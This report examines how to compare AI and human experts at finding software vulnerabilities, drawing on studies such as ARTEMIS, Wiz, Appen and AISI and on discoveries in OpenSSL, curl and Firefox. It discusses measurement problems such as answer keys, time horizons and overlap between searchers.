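| Participant | Valid findings | Share of reports valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest person | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
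| Third-highest person | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, who averaged 6.9 valid findings each. But together the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two people found. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) therefore cites the same study as evidence that AI found only 9 vulnerabilities where people found 49. Both descriptions are accurate, but the 9-to-49 comparison sets ARTEMIS against all the professionals combined, who had about ten times as many working hours.

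Neither number measures whether ARTEMIS found the same flaws as the experts. Eight of the ten experts found a flaw that let anyone control certain Windows machines through a web page. ARTEMIS examined the same product but reported only lesser problems, partly because it couldn't easily use a graphical interface. The same limitation helped it once, when it got into an old server that the experts had given up on because their browsers wouldn't open it.

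Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found all four at least once, but found one, an SQL injection flaw, only with the strongest hints. Lin and colleagues concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising vulnerabilities than exploiting them. A benchmark that tells an agent what to look for would not measure this difference.

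The human testers may have done worse because they had only four days of access, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. But the top scorer had studied the network from outside before the official start. Lin and colleagues say ten people were too few for a proper statistical test. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the result probably understates what AI could now do on the same network.

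The study lists every finding by title but gives no CWE labels. Many titles concern default passwords, missing authentication and outdated software, as expected on a large network. At least nine of the ten people reported a default password, while only one reported SQL injection. One report is too few to measure how well people find SQL injection flaws.

The testers were well-qualified professionals, and seven of the ten had found vulnerabilities with CVE records. But when they rated their own skills from 0 (no experience) to 10 (global expert), they averaged 7.4 for attacking web applications and only 4.2 for cryptography, in which nobody gave themselves more than 6. Beating all ten at finding cryptographic flaws would therefore not show that an AI system could beat a specialist in cryptography.

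### One challenge for each type

A later comparison, *AI Agents vs Humans* by the security company Wiz, did separate vulnerabilities by type. Wiz built ten challenges with Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Each represented a different type, such as stored cross-site scripting, an exposed database or a way around authentication. An experienced penetration tester first solved all ten to make sure they were fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each solved the same nine and failed the other, which required looking for leaked passwords in public code outside the target website.

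This comes closer to a category-by-category comparison, but one task per type is weak evidence about the rest of the category, for both the AI and the single human tester. Wiz also counted a challenge as solved if a model succeeded in only some of its runs, and in three of the nine the success rate was between 30% and 60%. One of these three involved a folder open to anyone on the internet, which Wiz says an experienced tester would find quickly.

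Wiz also describes an investigation of a real security incident in which an AI agent found nothing in about an hour and a person found the cause in about five minutes. But the agent was given a short list of web addresses from an earlier search, while the person had watched the agent fail and then ran a broader search. The gap may reflect the agent's starting information as much as its ability.

### Expert-level tasks and task length

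Evaluators often call a task "expert-level" without directly comparing AI and experts on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses the term for tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a model first completed such tasks in 2025. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' success rate on challenges requiring advanced or expert skill rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. These labels reflect how hard the evaluators think the tasks are, and don't show what share of them an actual expert would solve.

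Other studies test people who aren't experts. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-participant trial that AISI commissioned to learn how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Such a trial can show that AI makes novices more dangerous, but a system that outperformed the participants wouldn't necessarily be as good as a specialist.

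Task length gives a more precise measure of difficulty. Researchers time skilled people on each task, or estimate how long they would need, and then see how an AI system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. One common way to describe the fall is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the system's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls. The system succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is called its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4 to the power 1/b. If b is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

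The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The study estimated each model's 50% horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours when they could use two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Whether AI matches an expert on a six-hour task can therefore depend on how many tokens the evaluator allows.

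The human times are uncertain as well. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Other researchers have taken times from hacking contests. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) found that the models of the time could solve unaided only contest tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes, while the hardest had taken nearly 25 hours. But contest records usually give the fastest team's time. Peters (2025) acknowledges in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* that a typical expert would take longer, so using these times makes AI's horizon look too short.

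AISI's measure has also nearly reached its limit. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. But a model can complete a range by a single route without finding most of the network's weaknesses.

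Time horizons also combine results for different kinds of flaw. Suppose half of a test's four-hour tasks involve memory errors and half involve web applications. A system that solves all the memory tasks and none of the web tasks has the same success rate as one that solves half of each, so both could have a four-hour horizon. The tasks can also cover a narrow range of work. Peters (2025) notes in *extending cyber task horizons* that all the longer tasks in an earlier version of the research came from hacking contests, which represent only a small part of real offensive work.

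### Why one expert isn't enough

Experts also miss vulnerabilities, although the comparisons so far treat their performance as the standard. *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026) describes how the data company Appen tried to allow for these misses. Appen had two security experts independently review each of 41 of XBOW's web applications. A third expert then checked their findings, settled disagreements and added flaws that both had missed. The resulting answer key has 141 vulnerabilities in 16 families of CWE entries, including some that only one of the first two reviewers found.

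The choice of answer key can greatly change a baseline. If two reviewers each find ten flaws in an application, seven of them the same, and a third expert adds one more, the answer key has 14 flaws and each of the first two reviewers has a recall of 71%. If the first reviewer's list were the answer key instead, that reviewer's recall would be 100%. An AI system that found all 14 flaws would also have a recall of 100%, but four of its findings would be counted as false alarms even though they are real flaws.

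Appen's result also affects how to interpret XBOW's 2024 comparison. The 41 applications contain an average of 3.4 known vulnerabilities each, but XBOW measured only whether a tester captured the flag, so a person or an AI system could pass without finding the other vulnerabilities. According to another company that Sinanan-Singh cites, the original applications also contain comments and names that reveal some of the vulnerabilities.

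Of the 21 models that Appen tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 62.4% of the vulnerabilities. Appen counted a finding only if the model identified the correct CWE family and location in the code. The models' average recall varied widely between families.

| CWE family | Vulnerabilities in the answer key | Models' average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded secrets | 16 | 87% |
| Template injection | 10 | 81% |
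| Insecure storage | 16 | 63% |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 | 55% |
| Information disclosure | 20 | 44% |
| Authorization bypass | Not given | 29% |
| Session management | Not given | 18% |

The models found only 18% of the session management flaws in the answer key, but this doesn't establish that they are below human level. The key combines the work of three experts, and Appen hasn't published what each found alone. A single reviewer might find 90% of these flaws, or only 40%. The three experts may also have missed some flaws, and Appen is now having penetration testers check whether the models' other reports describe real vulnerabilities.

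### Which baselines give results by weakness

A claim that AI has human-level ability in a weakness category requires results for both people and AI in that category. The table shows which comparisons provide both.

| Comparison | Human standard | Human results by weakness | AI results by weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, 2024 | Five testers, separately and pooled | No | No |
| ARTEMIS | Ten testers, separately and pooled | List of findings without CWE labels | List of findings without CWE labels |
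| Wiz | One tester | One challenge per type | One challenge per type |
| AISI task lengths | Experts' times, some estimated | No | No |
| Appen | Combined findings of three reviewers | No | Yes, by CWE family |

Only Wiz has both kinds of result for named types, with one challenge per type. None of the five recruited a specialist for each category, so none tests the recall claim. The rate claim also has almost no direct evidence.

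Appen is probably closest to filling this gap. Its two reviewers worked separately, so comparing their original lists with the final answer key would give a human recall for each of the 16 families. The numbers would be small, though. Of the 12 known cross-site scripting flaws, the weakest model found five and the strongest eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Comparing a model with a reviewer would have the same problem. It would also cover only web applications, so it couldn't show how either compares with a specialist in operating systems, cryptography or hardware.

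## How could ability beyond the best human experts be detected?

Even a perfect score on a benchmark usually can't show that an AI system finds more than the best experts do. The answer key lists flaws that somebody has already discovered or planted, so a perfect score shows only that the system found flaws people already knew about. If the system also reports a real flaw that nobody knew about, the grader may count it as a false alarm.

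### The ceiling of an answer key

In an invented example, a project contains 20 vulnerabilities. Experts have found 12 of them, and those 12 form the answer key. System X reports exactly those 12, while System Y reports 11 of them plus six of the eight that the experts missed.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in the answer key | 12 | 11 |
| Real findings outside it | 0 | 6 |
| Measured recall | 100% | 92% |
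| Measured precision | 100% | 65% |
| True recall | 60% | 85% |

System X ranks first on both of the benchmark's measures, although System Y has found five more real vulnerabilities. A better answer key would let the benchmark measure greater ability, but only up to a limit. Appen's key combines the work of three experts, so a system could score higher than any one of them but never higher than all three together. Injected vulnerabilities have the same problem, because the best possible result is to find everything the benchmark's makers planted.

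Anthropic reached this ceiling in early 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had almost reached the limit of what the company's benchmarks could measure, so they had it search for vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. This also meant that the model could not succeed by remembering published answers. AISLE's founder, Fort, gives another reason for avoiding benchmarks, arguing in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* that no artificial test captures how hard it is to get a finding accepted by the maintainers of a project like OpenSSL, who have little time and reject anything that isn't clear-cut.

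Without an answer key, each finding needs separate confirmation. A sanitizer can confirm memory errors, as one did with the new flaws in the CyberGym study, and maintainers can confirm most other types. But nobody can calculate recall without knowing how many flaws the software contains. A new flaw may also be one that no expert looked for, so it suggests ability beyond the experts' only if there is reason to think they looked and missed it.

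### Flaws that survived decades of review

OpenSSL provides some of the best evidence of this kind. On 27 January 2026, the project disclosed twelve vulnerabilities, all discovered by AISLE's system. OpenSSL's chief technology officer, Tomáš Mráz, confirmed that AISLE had reported all twelve. Three had entered the code between 1998 and 2000. By Fort's account, teams including Google's had audited OpenSSL for over two decades, and fuzzing tools had run on it for millions of processor hours. AISLE's system also accounted for five of the next seven vulnerabilities, in April, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*.

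But AISLE lists ten of the twelve as low severity, one as moderate and one as high. Experts who hope for a reward or a reputation have little reason to spend weeks looking for low-severity flaws. The high-severity flaw is harder to explain that way. It was a stack overflow that NIST scored 9.8 out of 10, and many people would have wanted to find it.

The audits also covered OpenSSL as a whole, so they don't show how many people had read the flawed lines. Four of the twelve flaws are in code for PKCS#12, a file format for storing keys and certificates. Another affects post-quantum signatures, which OpenSSL added too recently for that code to have had decades of review.

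Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. It depended on two mistakes that were harmless in normal use and dangerous only together. The need to combine two mistakes is better evidence of skill than the flaw's age, because a reviewer could have noticed either one and reasonably dismissed it.

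The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library so heavily fuzzed that researchers have written papers on how to fuzz it. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw, and they see its discovery as a sign of a "qualitative difference" in what language models can do. They also think the flaw would be hard to exploit, so a skilled attacker might not have cared about it.

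Outsiders can't verify that everyone missed a flaw. Bruce Schneier endorsed AISLE's account in his blog post *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), and one commenter asked how anybody knew that Google had failed to find the flaws. The commenter offered no evidence for their own theory that Google had found them and passed them to US intelligence agencies. But spies and criminals do keep flaws secret, so the public record shows only when a flaw was first disclosed, and somebody may have found it long before.

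### Greater skill or more patience?

An AI system may be the first to find a flaw because it makes more attempts than human experts do. Suppose an expert has a 20% chance of spotting a certain flaw in one review, while an AI system has a 2% chance in one run. If the system makes 100 independent runs, its chance of finding the flaw at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Nine independent reviews by equally good experts would give about the same chance, but few projects can pay for nine reviews.

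The OpenBSD search was somewhat like this. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times for less than $20,000, and the runs produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The researchers told each agent to focus on a different file, starting with the files that Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws. The figures therefore show that examining many files closely had become cheap, but they don't give a success rate for repeated attempts at the same problem.

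AISLE gives a similar explanation for its OpenSSL results. It says that human reviewers have limited time and attention, while its system runs continuously and can examine unusual cases that would take people months. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training site, extends the argument to what happens after a flaw is found. It describes a flaw that a researcher could have classified as an authorization bypass and left there. Deeper investigation turned it into a way to run code on the server. PentesterLab suggests that AI's main advantage may be "making it economical to keep digging" when a person would reasonably have stopped.

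An experiment by AISLE partly supports this view. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, the company gave other models the relevant code for two of Mythos Preview's discoveries, including the OpenBSD flaw, along with context and hints. Some of the models identified the flaws. If a less capable model can identify a flaw once it has the right code, much of the difficulty lies in finding that code.

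But choosing the right piece of code is a large part of the work, as a reader objected in a discussion on LWN's *Firefox* (2026). Mythos had found its flaws without being told which function to examine. The same reader said that small models report bugs whether or not the code has any, which would make their success on a selected piece of code much less impressive.

Besides patience, AI may have an advantage in knowledge. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that a model trained on the world's open-source web software already understands how its parts interact and only needs somebody to ask the right question. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, writes on the blog daniel.haxx.se that AI tools can notice when curl's code breaks the rules of a network protocol or misuses another project's library, because they know details of both. No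 single specialist knows all of these details, though each is familiar to someone. An AI system could therefore find flaws that every individual expert would miss, even if it understood no subject better than the people who work on it.

### What overlap between searchers reveals

AI systems miss flaws too. In May 2026, Stenberg described a Mythos scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, a low-severity one. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, which left fewer easy flaws to find. Even so, the next release had 18 CVEs, the most in curl's history, and AISLE claims credit for six.

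A second round had the same result. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then sent in 29 reports, and within days curl's team had judged six worth a CVE number, all with low severity. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), and AISLE had a product to sell. The comparison also doesn't show how much computing each search used. But Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE's search, and curl's own team decided which reports were valid.

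A flaw that experts missed in a review is not necessarily beyond their ability to find. Mythos missed those six flaws, but it probably would have found some of them with different instructions or more runs. Likewise, the experts who missed the old OpenSSL flaws may have been able to find them on another day.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) directly measures the overlap between the findings of two systems that Google uses to search V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Big Sleep is an AI agent that reviews new code once a day. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and it usually starts testing new code within hours. The table shows what each reported between April and September 2026.

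| What was counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The top-ranked bug finder changes twice as the counting rule gets stricter. Many of Big Sleep's reports were about configuration problems that had little effect on security, and Fuzzilli's 178 reports seem to have included many duplicates that the tracking system hadn't recognised.

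The overlap between the specific vulnerabilities was 25%. Groß considers this an underestimate and also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, where the overlap was roughly 60%. One probable reason for the difference is that developers fix what the first system reports, so the second system can no longer find it.

Even at 60%, each system finds many vulnerabilities that the other can't. Big Sleep found more in total, but a fuzzer, which doesn't reason about the code, still found flaws that Big Sleep missed. An AI system could likewise find more vulnerabilities than human specialists without finding everything they find, which the recall claim requires.

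The findings of different AI models can overlap even less. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a study in which the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three open-source projects, using the same supporting software. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false positives and problems that an attacker couldn't reach. Of the 121, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by a single model.

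A model's cost did not reliably predict what it would add. Mythos cost $303 to run and produced the most validated findings. GLM-5.3 cost $22 and found validated issues that neither of the other two models reported, although it was the worst at judging which issues an attacker could exploit.

### Estimating what nobody has found

When searchers find few of the same flaws, many others may remain undiscovered. Suppose two people search a project independently and each finds 20 flaws, ten of which they both found. The second person found half of the first person's flaws, which suggests that this person finds about half of all the flaws in the project. The project would then have about 40 flaws. Together the two people found 30, so about ten remain.

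Now suppose that only two of their flaws are the same. The second person has found a tenth of the first person's flaws, so the 20 that the second person found are probably about a tenth of the total, which would be 200. Together they have found 38 and missed about 162.

Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and estimate the population from the share of marked animals in a later catch. If the two searchers find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

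N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true of software. If some flaws are easy for everyone to find, the searchers' results will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if the searchers are good at finding different kinds of flaws, because their results will overlap less. In the extreme case, a fuzzer might find every flaw of one type and an AI system every flaw of another, leaving none to find even though their results didn't overlap at all.

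Both studies depart from these assumptions. Fuzzilli and Big Sleep work very differently, and each can keep the other from finding a flaw by reporting it first. Both effects reduce the overlap between their findings without adding hidden flaws, so the 25% figure is weak evidence about how many vulnerabilities remain in V8.

Echo's result is more suggestive, because all three searchers were language models with the same supporting software. If they found different issues because their abilities differ, a fourth model would probably find more. If the differences were due to chance, as they are between repeated runs of one model, more runs would find more. Either way, the projects probably contain flaws that none of the three reported.

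False reports could weaken that conclusion, since two models are less likely to make the same mistake than to find the same real flaw. Echo put 55 findings that models had rated high or critical through automated testing, which confirmed 31 as high severity. Some of the other 24 may be real but less serious. If many of the 100 issues that only one model found aren't real, the models agree more than they seem to.

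Capture-recapture also can't count flaws that no searcher could find. If neither of two experts can recognise a kind of mistake, they may still agree on everything they do find, and the estimate will be that they have found nearly all the flaws. Adding an AI system that can recognise the mistake would reveal the flaws they missed. But an AI system trained mostly on what people have written about security might well miss the same kinds of mistake as the experts.

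### Flaws that have no CWE entry

CWE lists only known kinds of mistake, so finding an entirely new kind of flaw would not raise a system's coverage score. Analysts would probably give the flaw the nearest existing label or a placeholder such as "NVD-CWE-Other".

CWE-1461, the new entry for hardware simulation mismatches, shows how much human work it takes to turn a problem into a category. MITRE credits a working group of 26 people, who discussed and revised the entry repeatedly to settle what it should cover and how it relates to existing CWE concepts. They also refined its examples and its guidance for engineers. AI helped draft parts of the text, which experts then reviewed and edited.

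A new entry like this shows that specialists have agreed on how to describe a problem, which may happen years after people first encounter it. If an AI system found a new kind of flaw, the first few examples might look like oddities. Someone, or perhaps another AI system, would have to notice what they had in common before MITRE could write an entry.

Stenberg had seen no sign of such a discovery by May 2026. In his experience, AI tools find "the usual and established kind of errors", just more of them. He bases this mainly on curl, a mature C program whose developers have worked for years to prevent most common mistakes.

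James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing web security, deliberately looked for new attack techniques. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, describes Kettle's HTTP Terminator, an autonomous system for inventing HTTP desync attacks, which exploit differences in how servers determine where one web request ends and the next begins. According to Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), the system generates and tests tens of thousands of possible techniques and has produced some that Kettle hadn't thought of.

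Kettle's biography in his *HTTP Terminator executive summary* credits him with pioneering desync attacks and presenting new research at the Black Hat security conference ten years running. Few people could provide a tougher comparison for an AI system. When a system produces working ideas that such a specialist hadn't considered, it has gone beyond the specialist's own findings in at least one narrow area.

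But Kettle's own expertise contributed to the result, because the system follows his research method. Testing tens of thousands of ideas is also partly a matter of patience. A new attack technique isn't necessarily a new kind of weakness, either. CWE already has an entry for inconsistent interpretation of web requests (CWE-444), so new desync techniques could fall within a category that a coverage map had long marked as filled.

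PentesterLab sees the system as a research partner for experts rather than a replacement. It also highlights Kettle's observation that giving a model more context can make it less creative by tying it too closely to known techniques. If this is true of vulnerability research more generally, a prompt built around CWE's categories could make a system better at finding weaknesses that fit those categories and worse at finding any that don't.

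### Could an elite human have found them?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given the most direct answer so far. In April 2026, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an "elite human researcher" could have found any of them. It also reports that Mozilla had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't. By this account, the model matched the best human researchers in the kinds of flaw it could find, with no sign that it had surpassed them.

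Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* classes 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It describes a 20-year-old bug and a 15-year-old one that appears only when several unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser coincide. Some of the others were ways out of the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding such escapes.

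Mozilla based its judgement on a comparison of the model's reports with years of reports from leading researchers. This is reasonable evidence that the flaws are of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that a person would have found them, since a flaw can be easy to follow in a clear report and still be almost impossible to notice in millions of lines of code. A reader on LWN made this distinction, arguing that people might understand a particular bug perfectly well even if they could never find it.

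Carlini and colleagues describe the FFmpeg flaw as a sign of a qualitative difference because people and fuzzers had years to find it and didn't. Mozilla instead looks at whether a person could have found a flaw. The same 20-year-old bug could support both views, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what "beyond human" means.

The case that AI has passed the experts is much stronger if speed counts. Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 Firefox security bugs a month through most of 2025, and 423 in April 2026.

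| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* argues that the bugs were remarkable for their number, not for being exotic, and that no human team could have found so many so quickly. Finding more bugs in a limited time is an advantage in recall, even if a human team could find the same bugs given ten more years, because users would be exposed in the meantime.

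The figures don't show how much of the increase came from the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 fixes in Firefox 148, but Mozilla had since built a system for running models on many files at once. Another LWN reader pointed out that the two models didn't search the same code under the same conditions.

The table also shows that fuzzing and outside researchers were still finding bugs in the month when Mythos found the most. Mythos might have found some of these later, but Mozilla's claim that it matches people in every category doesn't mean that it finds every flaw they find.

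Mozilla's logs also show the models trying many times, without success, to escape Firefox's sandbox by a method that human researchers had used before. The method was to tamper with objects that the browser's more privileged code relied on, and Mozilla had since redesigned Firefox to prevent this. The failures suggest that the redesign works, and also that the models were drawing on ideas that people had already had.

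Mozilla doubts that future models will discover kinds of vulnerability that humans can't understand. Engineers build programs like Firefox in parts so that people can reason about whether each part is correct, and Mozilla argues that this keeps the possible mistakes understandable too. Kettle's results don't contradict this, because he could understand his system's new techniques once he saw them. But Mozilla sees a risk that as AI writes more code, people will no longer be able to understand it. Experts might then be unable to judge whether a person could have found a particular flaw, even after seeing it.
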